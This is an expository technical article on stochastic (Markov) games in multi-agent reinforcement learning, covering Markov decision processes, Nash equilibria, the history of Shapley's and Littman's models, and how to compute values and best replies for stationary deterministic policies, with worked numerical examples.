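# Stochastic games in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and their reduction to a payoff table over stationary deterministic policies

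## Decision processes, games and equilibrium

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in an environment that changes partly because of their actions. At each step, all the agents choose actions simultaneously and each receives a reward. The next state of the environment is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the agents' actions. Game theorists have worked with the model since the 1950s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn how to behave from trial, error and reward, adopted it in the 1990s, and it became a common framework for settings where several such programs learn side by side. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists applications in advertising and pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing AI.

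The full model is hard to handle because an agent's next action may depend on everything that has happened so far. One way to simplify it is to allow each agent only stationary deterministic policies, which assign one fixed action to each state. A finite game has finitely many such policies, so the restricted game fits in a table whose rows are one agent's policies, whose columns are another's, and whose cells give the payoff to each agent. Whether the table represents the original game well depends on whether these policies are enough. A stochastic game combines the Markov decision process, which has one agent and a changing environment, with the one-shot game, which has several agents and an environment that doesn't change. Stationary deterministic policies are all a single agent needs, but they can fall short for several agents, even in a game with two actions each.

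### One agent in a changing environment

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, a reward for each state and action, and, again for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a slippery corridor as the smallest useful example:

- States: three cells in a row, L, M and R. An agent that reaches R stays there.
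- Actions: left and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is.
- Rewards: 1 on entering R, and 0 at all other times.

The action "right" leads from M to R with probability 0.8, whether the agent has just arrived in M or has already slipped there ten times. This is the Markov property. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman defines it as the condition that, given all past states and actions, the distribution of the next state depends only on the last state and action. Whether the property holds depends on how the state is described as well as on the world. If every slip made the floor wetter, the cell alone would no longer be enough, and a modeller would have to add the number of slips to the state.

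The agent's aim is to make the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible, where each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. Take β = 0.9 and suppose that the agent always moves right. Write V(M) for the value of M, the expected discounted sum from M onwards. With probability 0.8 the agent collects 1 and is done. With probability 0.2 it is still in M a step later, facing the same prospect at nine tenths of the worth:

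V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), so V(M) = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.976.

The same reasoning gives V(L) ≈ 0.857. Moving left once from M and then always moving right is worth only 0.72 × 0.857 + 0.18 × 0.976 ≈ 0.79, so moving right is better at M.

The best policy in the corridor is stationary and deterministic. Neyman proves David Blackwell's classical result that in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor β below 1, some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use memory or randomness. The proof starts with any guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the most that one action can bring, counting its immediate reward plus β times the average guess for the next state. Shapley's theory of stochastic games rests on the same method. If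 two sets of guesses differ by at most d, the updated sets differ by at most βd, so repeated updating makes all starting guesses converge to the same values. In the corridor, starting from zeros, the successive figures for M are 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970, and for L they are 0, 0.576 and 0.783. Once the values have converged, at least one action in each state attains the maximum, and a policy that always takes such an action is optimal. Randomizing between actions cannot do better, because an average never exceeds the largest value averaged.

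### Several agents and a single step

A one-shot game has a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every joint action, that is, for every combination of one action per agent. The agents choose simultaneously and the game is over. Two agents and a handful of actions make a table. The best-known one is the prisoner's dilemma, here with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, the row agent's first:

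| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An action is a best reply if no other action gives the agent a higher payoff, given the other agents' actions. Against a cooperator, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the best reply to either action, and the same is true for the column agent.

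*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses best replies to define a general solution for games. A list of strategies, one for each player, "counters" a second list if each strategy in it does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, so no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect, which gives each a payoff of 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

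Checking every cell in this way finds all the pure equilibria of a table, meaning those in which each agent takes a definite action. There may be none. In matching pennies each agent shows heads or tails; the row agent wins if the coins match and the column agent wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

At heads–heads, the column agent does better by switching to tails. The row agent then does better by switching to tails, the column agent by switching back to heads, and the row agent by switching back to heads, which returns play to heads–heads. So in every cell, one agent does better by switching.

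The game has an equilibrium if agents can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and an agent judges it by its expected payoff. If the row agent shows heads with probability p, the column agent expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. If p is above 1/2, tails is strictly better for the column agent, so the row agent should always show tails, which contradicts p being above 1/2. The same argument in reverse rules out p below 1/2. So p must be 1/2, and by symmetry the column agent must also play each action with probability 1/2. Each agent then expects 0. Neither can gain by changing strategy, but neither gains by randising either, because heads and tails have the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays each half the time. An agent always has a deterministic best reply, but the equilibrium of this game requires both agents to randomise.

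Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof maps each list of strategies, one per player, to the set of lists that are best responses to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some list belongs to its own set of best responses. The proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium or establish that there is only one. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Nash noted that when two players have exactly opposed interests, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that payoffs may differ between equilibria in other games.

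An equilibrium is a consistency condition, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, and does not imply that anyone will reach it. A program that learns matching pennies by always taking the action that currently looks best cannot represent the equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action with probability one half, and it will cycle through the four cells of the payoff table for as long as it trains.

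### The two ideas together

In a stochastic game, the payoff table depends on a state, and the agents' joint action influences the next state. The game is a Markov decision process if there is only one agent, and a repeated one-shot game if there is only one state. If each agent in the repeated game always plays the same action, discounting only rescales the table. At β = 0.9, every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma grows tenfold, to 30, 50, 0 and 10, and defecting remains the best reply. Agents with memory can make threats and promises, so defecting need not be their best reply.

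Neyman points out that if all the other agents hold to stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the others absorbed into the environment. By Blackwell's result, that agent then has a stationary deterministic best reply. This is the strongest argument for limiting the payoff table to stationary deterministic policies. If an agent can't find a better policy in the table, it can't find one outside the table either, as long as the others don't change theirs. Garrido-Merchán notes that the equivalence breaks down when the others are still learning, and in multi-agent reinforcement learning they usually are.

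The simple updating of values does not carry over from the corridor, where the value of a state was the maximum over the agent's actions. Garrido-Merchán gives a small case in which that step has no obvious counterpart. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, with no immediate reward. If both choose 0, they move to a state worth 10 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2. Otherwise, they move to a state worth 0 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. At β = 0.9, the payoff table has (9, 0) in the cell where both choose 0 and (0, 9) in the other three. Taking agent 1's maximum would give the current state a value of 9 for agent 1, but agent 2 can rule out that cell by choosing 1, and agent 1 gets 0 in every equilibrium. The value of a state therefore depends on how the agents resolve the game they play there, and a game may have more than one equilibrium, as the stag hunt does.

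### Where the model came from

Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version, as described by Takahashi (1962) in *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies*, has two players with opposed interests and a finite number of positions. At each position, both players choose from a finite list of actions, player 1 collects a gain from player 2, and the game either stops, always with some positive probability, or moves to another position. Shapley solved it by attaching to each position a one-shot "dummy" game, whose payoffs are the immediate gain plus the expected value of the next position. The values are correct when each position's value equals the value of its dummy game. Repeatedly updating any starting guess converges to these values for the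 same reason as in the corridor example, with the chance of stopping in place of discounting.

A decade later, two papers in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal extended the model to any number of players with any interests. Both use a fixed-point theorem, as Nash did, to prove that an equilibrium exists when players may randomise. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind firms competing for a market, where decisions in one period affect the conditions of competition in the next. Each player has its own discount factor. Fink remarked that for two players the results are Shapley's, which is a little loose because Fink's two players need not have opposing interests. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, credits Fink for a closely related proof and allows infinitely many actions in each state.

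A Markov decision process can treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) therefore proposed the Markov game and worked it out for two players with opposed interests. Littman used a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid to compare Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that looks for deterministic policies, with minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the worst the opponent can do and may randomise. A player trained by Q-learning against a copy of itself won 76.3% of games against a hand-written opponent that did not adapt to it, while the best minimax-Q player won 53.7%. Littman then froze each trained player and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5% of these games, below the break-even result that a fully trained player should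 reach. The Q-learning players won none of several thousand games, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman regretted not having used the older name, "stochastic games", and observed that Shapley's 1953 results came before Markov decision processes, which Littman dates to 1957. The general model therefore preceded its single-agent special case. Littman also recalled putting off the version with arbitrary interests until the next deadline, and finding it so subtle that it is still "not really clear" whether it can be meaningfully solved. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, was an early attempt to extend Littman's framework in that direction.

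Garrido-Merchán's monograph, dated November 2026, treats the training of several agents at once as a stochastic game. If a program estimates what each joint action is worth to each agent, its estimates for any one state form a payoff table, whose entries change during training. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, study how hard it is to compute an equilibrium when the game is already known. They prove that for two agents who take turns, so that only one has a real choice in each state, the problem is equivalent in difficulty to finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-agent table. They also construct three-agent games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so it cannot be written exactly as fractions.

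## Writing down the game: states, joint actions, transitions and rewards

A finite discounted stochastic game has six ingredients. In the notation of Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, they are:

- a finite set of n agents;
- a finite set X of states;
- for each agent i, a finite set Aⁱ of actions, with joint actions written a = (a¹, …, aⁿ);
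- transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a), the chance that the next state is x′ when the agents take joint action a in state x;
- rewards Rⁱ(x, a), the number that agent i receives when the agents take joint action a in state x;
- for each agent i, a discount factor βⁱ between 0 and 1.

At each step, every agent sees the current state x, then picks an action without seeing what the others are picking. The state and the joint action a determine every agent's reward, and the next state is drawn from P(· | x, a).

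Definitions of a stochastic game differ in their details. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, give each agent costs to minimise, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and include a random starting state. Garrido-Merchán lets a reward depend on the next state as well, but averaging over next states gives Rⁱ(x, a) again. In the slippery corridor, for example, the reward of 1 for entering R becomes an expected reward of 0.8 for moving right in M. These choices don't limit which games can be described, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives all agents one discount factor, which rules out games in which one agent is more patient than another.

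### A prisoner's dilemma with a state

Arslan and Yüksel tested their learning method on a game that is about as small as a stochastic game can be. Two agents each cooperate or defect. State 1 stands for "both cooperated at the last step" and state 2 for "at least one defected", but this record is wrong with probability e. With e = 0.1 the whole game is four lines:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Rewards | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 |
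|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2, −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The same four lines apply in both states, and play starts in either state with probability 1/2. Arslan and Yüksel ran their simulation with e = 0.3 and did not report a discount factor. With e = 0.3, a defection lowers the chance that the next state is 1 only from 0.7 to 0.3. If two agents cooperate in state 1 and defect in state 2, this drop is too small to outweigh a defector's immediate gain of 1, however patient the agents are. The calculations below therefore use e = 0.1, with β = 0.9 for both agents.

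Suppose both agents follow this reciprocating rule. From state 1 they cooperate and collect 1 each per step until the record goes wrong, which takes ten steps on average. They then defect, although both had been cooperating, and collect nothing until an opposite error returns them to state 1, again after ten steps on average. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a general problem with noisy signals, since a rule that punishes defection must sometimes punish an innocent partner.

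This state affects neither the rewards nor the next state, and serves only as a memory. Without it, an agent limited to stationary deterministic policies can only always cooperate or always defect. Both agents then defect whatever the discount factor, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents without memory. With the state, each agent has two more policies, the reciprocating rule and its reverse. If one agent reciprocates, the other's current action affects how it is treated at the next step. Arslan and Yüksel report that mutual reciprocation is an equilibrium when the agents are patient enough and e is small enough.

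Two agents can use a state like this one because each can react to it and expect the other to do so, whereas a single agent in a fixed environment would have no use for it. Adding a detail to the state can therefore create equilibria in a game even if the detail does not affect anyone's rewards, so the modeller's choice of state partly determines which kinds of cooperation are possible.

The state is also a rather poor memory, because state 2 doesn't show who defected. Each agent can work out what the other did from its own action and reward, since for either action it takes, the two possible rewards differ. For example, an agent that cooperated and received −1 knows that the other defected. But a stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it can't use this information to tailor the agent's response.

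### What the state has to contain

With several agents, the Markov property must hold for the joint action and for every agent's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sees a camera image but not its own velocity. The robot can see the same image at two different velocities, and the same action then leads to different places. Adding recent images or a velocity estimate to the state restores the Markov property, as a count of the slips would in the corridor with the wet floor.

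In a game, the other agents' memories matter as well. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, and an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. The world has no state, but from the agent's point of view the environment has one, which is the opponent's next move. Garrido-Merchán works this out as a decision process with two states. At β = 0.6, always cooperating is worth 7.5 and always defecting 6.5, but the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81. An agent that lacked the state could not represent that policy. If the agent can't see or reconstruct the opponent's memory, it faces a partially observable problem instead of a Markov decision process.

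The full history of play always satisfies the Markov property when it is used as the state. Garrido-Merchán notes that any repeated game is a stochastic game with the full history as its state. But the number of histories grows exponentially with time and no state ever recurs, so an agent can't learn from repeated visits. The usual compromise is to keep only the last few rounds. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives the number of states as m²ⁿ for two players with m actions each who remember n rounds. With two actions, that is 4 states for one round of memory, 16 for two rounds and 1,024 for five. Models of competing sellers also use past actions as the state. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of how pricing programs come to collude, the state consists of the actions that all the sellers took, so two sellers with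 ten possible prices each would have 100 states.

A missing state variable can be hard to notice. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent with an incomplete state learns biased value estimates and performs badly, but looks just like an agent that fails for another reason, such as sparse rewards. The sign of a missing variable is that the past helps with prediction. For example, two reciprocating agents playing the dilemma cooperate in half of the steps over a long run. An observer who doesn't know that there is a state therefore predicts cooperation with probability 0.5 at every step, with an average squared error of 0.25. An observer who uses the previous step predicts 0.9 after joint cooperation and 0.1 after joint defection, which cuts the error to 0.09, a drop of 64%.

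Mysore uses a fractional drop of this kind as a score. A first model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and two further models predict the remaining error, one using earlier observations and one without them. Mysore tested the score on 16 pairings of a simulated control task with a learning algorithm, adding noise that carried over from one step to the next. Training with the noise significantly lowered rewards in 13 pairings, but the score rose with the noise in only 7. It fell in 8, because in tasks with few variables the first model had already learned the pattern that the score was supposed to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is complete. In a separate pole-balancing test with part of the state hidden, the score did detect the missing information, and a policy with access to past observations recovered all the lost performance.

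Another symptom of incomplete observations is that two ways of estimating the same value disagree. One adds up the rewards that followed, and the other adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) shows that the two agree when observations are complete and that the gap widens as more of the state is hidden. For some policies, though, the gap can be zero even when some of the state is hidden. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) instead offers a formal statistical test for recorded data.

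These methods were developed for single agents. In a game, the past also helps with prediction when the other agents are still changing their policies, so a warning from these methods during training may have nothing to do with the state. Collecting the data with all policies held fixed rules out policy changes as the cause.

### How fast joint actions multiply

Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions in every state. Six agents have 4,096, and ten have more than a million. With 100 states, the five-agent game needs 102,400 lines like the four in the dilemma's table. Each line holds five rewards and 100 transition probabilities, which makes about 10.8 million numbers in total.

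A learning agent has to store more estimates if it tracks the other agents' actions. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, compare joint-action learners, which use the past actions of all agents, with independent learners, which use only their own. In the five-agent game, a joint-action learner that stores an estimate for each state and joint action needs 102,400 estimates, while an independent learner needs 400. The independent learner's estimates are accurate only as long as the other agents' policies stay the same.

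Structure in the game can also reduce the number of transition probabilities to list. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) considers games in which each player has a local state affected only by that player's own actions, while rewards depend on all players. With five agents, each with ten local states and four actions, there are 100,000 joint states, and a full list of transition probabilities would have about ten trillion entries. Five separate lists, one per agent, have 2,000 entries in total. Each player's policy in that paper depends only on its own local state, which is a strong restriction. The dilemma doesn't fit this structure because its state depends on both agents' actions, which is what allows them to reciprocate.

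### Who sees what

The definition has every agent see the state but leaves open whether an agent also sees the other agents' actions and rewards. Arslan and Yüksel assume only that each agent knows its own actions, its own costs and the sequence of states. An agent need not know that other agents exist. Arslan and Yüksel object to methods in which agents exchange their actions and objectives so that each can compute an equilibrium at every step, partly because of the computation required and partly because such methods assume that an agent wants to find an equilibrium, when it may simply want to do well for itself.

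In some systems, it is realistic to assume that agents see the state but not each other's actions. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a surface on which an array of tiny valves steers an object with jets of air. An overhead camera tracks the object and sends its position to every valve's controller, and each controller learns only from that position and its own actions. The same assumption fits markets where everyone sees a common price and road networks where an app broadcasts delays.

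The payoff table over stationary deterministic policies does not depend on what agents observe of one another's actions and rewards, because those policies use only the current state. These observations do matter for learning, since an agent with less information may take longer to find its best reply.

Hiding part of the state is a more serious change, which makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy as examples. A single agent with partial observations can replace its history with a set of probabilities for the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán explains that this doesn't work with several agents, because what the others will do depends on what they have seen, so each agent has to form beliefs about the others' histories, and about their beliefs in turn.

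Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with two rescuers. A victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. Together they score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. If they could pool their signals, their expected score would be 6. If they can't, the best rule depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 2, both should follow their own signals, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals gives −0.4, so they should ignore them and always go to the same door, which gives 0.

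An agent is guaranteed to have a stationary deterministic best reply only if it sees the whole state. If it sees only part of the state, its best reply may need memory, so a payoff table limited to policies that map each observation to one action may leave that reply out.

### Moving together or in turn

Two agents move simultaneously in the model's sense if neither sees the other's choice before making its own, even if they act an hour apart. In matching pennies, a column agent that sees the row agent's coin first wins every time, and the row agent's expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.

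Turn-taking fits the same definition if only one agent has a real choice in each state. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, built a game of this kind, here the keep-or-send game. Agent 1 chooses in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2, transitions involve no chance, and β is 3/4 for both:

| State | Choice | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 | Next state |
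|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Agent 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1 does best if play reaches state 2 and stays there, since it then receives 3 at every step. Agent 2 also receives a reward in state 2, but its largest reward comes when agent 1 sends, and agent 1 can send again only after agent 2 returns play to state 1. If both always send, agent 2 receives 3 at every other step and agent 1 receives nothing.

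Turn-taking removes the need to randomise when two agents have exactly opposed interests. Garrido-Merchán makes this claim without the restriction, but the keep-or-send game is a counterexample. Each agent has only two stationary deterministic policies, keep and send, and for each of the four pairs of policies one agent gains by switching. Zinkevich and colleagues found this surprising because agents usually randomise to keep an opponent guessing, and here each agent knows the state and what the other has done when it acts.

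The definition gives each agent the same actions in every state, but agent 2 has nothing to decide in state 1. Zinkevich and colleagues let the available actions vary with the state and give the waiting agent a single action that does nothing. A modeller could instead let the waiting agent choose "keep" or "send" with no effect, but the payoff table would then contain duplicate rows and columns for policies that differ only in that choice.

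A modeller can also turn a simultaneous game into a turn-taking one by letting one agent see the other's move, but this adds states. If agent 2 in the dilemma could see agent 1's action before choosing, each step would split into two half-steps. Agent 1 would move in one of the two original states, and agent 2 would move in one of four new states, each combining an original state with agent 1's action, for six states in total. Each half-step would need a discount factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, to keep the discount at 0.9 for a full round.

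### Common, opposed and mixed rewards

Yongacoglu and colleagues use the term "team" for the case where all agents have the same reward function and discount factor. A single planner controlling every agent would face a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions, so some stationary deterministic joint policy is optimal from every state. No agent can gain by deviating from this policy on its own, because the others would gain too and the policy would not have been optimal. A team's payoff table therefore always contains a pure equilibrium.

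It may contain worse ones as well. Garrido-Merchán uses a one-state example with three actions, in which both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All three cells on the diagonal are equilibria. If an agent's partner is still trying actions at random, the agent's average reward is −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2, so it learns to prefer action 2. When both agents do this, they settle on 4, although both would prefer 10. Yongacoglu and colleagues also define a wider class, common interest games, in which the agents' rewards may differ but every agent strictly prefers the same set of joint policies to all the rest.

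Rewards are opposed if there are two agents and one always gains what the other loses, as in matching pennies and Littman's soccer game. The agents' interests are opposed over the whole game only if their discount factors are also equal. Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2 one unit of reward now and gets back 1.5 at the next step. The rewards sum to zero at each step, but if agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and agent 2 has 0.5, the exchange is worth 0.35 to agent 1 and 0.25 to agent 2. Both are better off because agent 2 discounts the later repayment more heavily.

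In all other games, including both examples, the rewards are mixed, with some room for mutual benefit and some conflict. In the dilemma, the two rewards add up to 2 after joint cooperation, 1 after a lone defection and 0 after joint defection. In the keep-or-send game, the total is 4 when agent 2 keeps and 0 when it sends, yet agent 2 may still prefer to send. Games with mixed rewards are not guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium. The dilemma's payoff table has one, but the keep-or-send table has none.

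## Computing what a fixed joint policy is worth

Each cell of a payoff table records the agents' payoffs when they all follow fixed policies, so filling in the table starts with computing those payoffs for one joint policy. Arslan and Yüksel describe the underlying process as a controlled Markov process, a random sequence of states whose transition probabilities depend on the agents' actions. Under a fixed joint policy s, the agents always take joint action s(x) in state x, and the next state is x′ with probability P(x′ | x, s(x)). The distribution of the next state then depends only on x, so the states form an ordinary Markov chain.

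Suppose that both agents in the prisoner's dilemma with a state reciprocate, cooperating in state 1 and defecting in state 2. Of the game's four lines, only joint cooperation now matters in state 1 and only joint defection in state 2. With one row per current state, the transition probabilities and the reward to each agent are:

P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], r = (1, 0).

### The value equation

As in the slippery corridor, the value of a state is the reward collected there plus β times the average value of the next state. For all states together this reads V = r + βPV, which for the two reciprocating agents at β = 0.9 means:

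V(1) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(1) + 0.1 × V(2))

V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 × V(1) + 0.9 × V(2))

Moving the unknowns to one side gives 0.19 V(1) − 0.09 V(2) = 1 and 0.19 V(2) = 0.09 V(1), so V = (6.786, 3.214). Uninterrupted cooperation would be worth 10, so errors in the record reduce the agents' value by about a third even if they start in state 1.

For any number of states, the same rearrangement gives (I − βP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, so V = (I − βP)^(−1) r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that this inverse exists whenever β is below 1. A square matrix lacks an inverse only if it turns some list of numbers, not all zero, into a list of zeros. Let z be any list that is not all zeros, and let m be the size of its entry farthest from zero. Every entry of Pz is an average of entries of z, so no entry of βPz is larger than βm in size. Subtracting βPz from z therefore leaves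 a number of size at least (1 − β)m, which is more than zero, in the position of that entry. At β = 1 the inverse does not exist, because averaging a list of equal numbers leaves it unchanged, and so I − P turns it into zeros.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives the formula by summing the discounted rewards r + βPr + β²P²r + ⋯, where Pᵗ gives the probabilities of each state after t steps. The sum shows that the entry in row x and column y of the inverse is the expected number of visits to y when play starts in x, where a visit after t steps counts as βᵗ. For the reciprocating agents, the inverse is [[6.786, 3.214], [3.214, 6.786]]. Each row adds up to 10, the discounted length of the game. Starting from state 1, the agents make 6.786 discounted visits to state 1 and collect a reward of 1 on each.

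The work of solving the equations directly grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. The alternative is to start from a guess and apply V = r + βPV repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most β each time. Starting from zeros, this method takes 59 rounds to bring both values in the dilemma within 0.01 of their exact values. The closer β is to 1, the more rounds it takes.

### A value belongs to a joint policy

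The same method works for randomised policies if the rewards and transition probabilities are averaged over the agents' actions. Garrido-Merchán uses it to show how little we can infer about either agent's policy from the value of the joint policy. The example is a game between two agents with opposed interests, in which play alternates between two states whatever the agents do. State 0 is matching pennies. In state 1, the row agent receives 0 or 3 from its first action and 2 or −1 from its second, depending on the column agent's choice. The row agent plays its first action with probability 0.8 in both states, and the column agent plays its first action with probability 0.25.

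The row agent's average reward is −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1, so at β = 0.9 its values are 6.711 and 7.789. The most it can guarantee from state 0 against any opponent is 4.737, and it exceeds that only because the column agent plays badly. If the column agent switches to its best reply while the row agent keeps the same policy, the row agent's average rewards fall to −0.6 and 0.4, and its value from state 0 drops to −1.263.

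So a high score in training may be due more to the opponent than to the policy. To judge the row agent's policy on its own, one has to find the column agent's best reply to it, which is a single-agent problem.

### What one agent faces when the others hold still

Write s⁻ⁱ(x) for the fixed actions that the agents other than i take in state x. The Markov decision process left for agent i has the same states, agent i's own actions, and:

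- transitions Pⁱ(x′ | x, aⁱ) = P(x′ | x, aⁱ, s⁻ⁱ(x));
- rewards rⁱ(x, aⁱ) = Rⁱ(x, aⁱ, s⁻ⁱ(x)).

If the others randomise, both quantities become averages over the others' actions. In the dilemma, an agent that plays against a reciprocating opponent faces this decision process:

| State | Own action | Reward | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
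| 1 | Defect | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cooperate | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Defect | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each policy the opponent might follow gives a different decision process, so the dilemma contains eight, one for each of the four stationary deterministic policies of each agent. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) uses such a collection to reduce proofs about games to proofs about decision processes. For two players with opposed interests, it checks whether a pair of policies is optimal in the game by checking whether each policy is optimal in the decision process obtained by fixing the other.

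The agent's best reply follows from its Q-factors. Q(x, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β × Σ P(x′ | x, a) × max_b Q(x′, b),

where the sum runs over next states x′ and the maximum over the agent's actions b. Arslan and Yüksel write the equation with a minimum, since their agents reduce costs. An action is part of a best reply in state x exactly when its Q-factor is the largest there.

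To test whether reciprocating is a best reply to a reciprocating opponent, put its values, 6.786 and 3.214, in place of the maxima:

- cooperating in state 1: 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 6.786 + 0.1 × 3.214) = 6.786;
- defecting in state 1: 2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6.786 + 0.9 × 3.214) = 5.214;
- cooperating in state 2: −1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6.786 + 0.9 × 3.214) = 2.214;
- defecting in state 2: 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6.786 + 0.9 × 3.214) = 3.214.

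The largest value in each state equals the one substituted into the equation, so these four numbers solve it and reciprocating is a best reply to itself. Defecting in state 1 brings an extra 1 immediately but reduces the discounted future by 2.571. An agent that always defects earns 2 instead of 1 on each visit to state 1, but if it starts there it makes only 1.9 discounted visits instead of 6.786, for a total of 3.8.

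This test needed a candidate policy, which policy iteration finds by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. Suppose the search starts with always defecting, which is worth 3.8 in state 1 and 1.8 in state 2 against the reciprocating opponent. Cooperating once and then going back to defecting is worth 4.24 in state 1, up from 3.8, but only 0.8 in state 2, down from 1.8. The improved policy therefore cooperates in state 1 and defects in state 2. Its values are 6.786 and 3.214, and the search ends because no single change of action raises either. In general, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last in every state. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but for a fixed discount factor, the textbook gives a limit on the number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

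### Why there is always a solution

The Q-factor equation contains a maximum, so inverting a matrix no longer solves it. Repeated updating still works, as it did for the values in the slippery corridor, because taking a maximum can't widen the gap between two tables of Q-factors. Suppose the tables differ by at most d in every entry, and action b has the largest entry for some state in the first table. The second table's entry for b is at most d lower, so its maximum for that state is at most d below the first table's. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d, and each update still narrows the gap to at most βd.

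This property, called contraction, guarantees exactly one solution. An update leaves any solution unchanged but would bring two different solutions closer together, so there can't be two. Successive updates change the entries by at most some amount c, then βc, then β²c, and so on. These changes add up to a finite total, so the tables converge to a solution.

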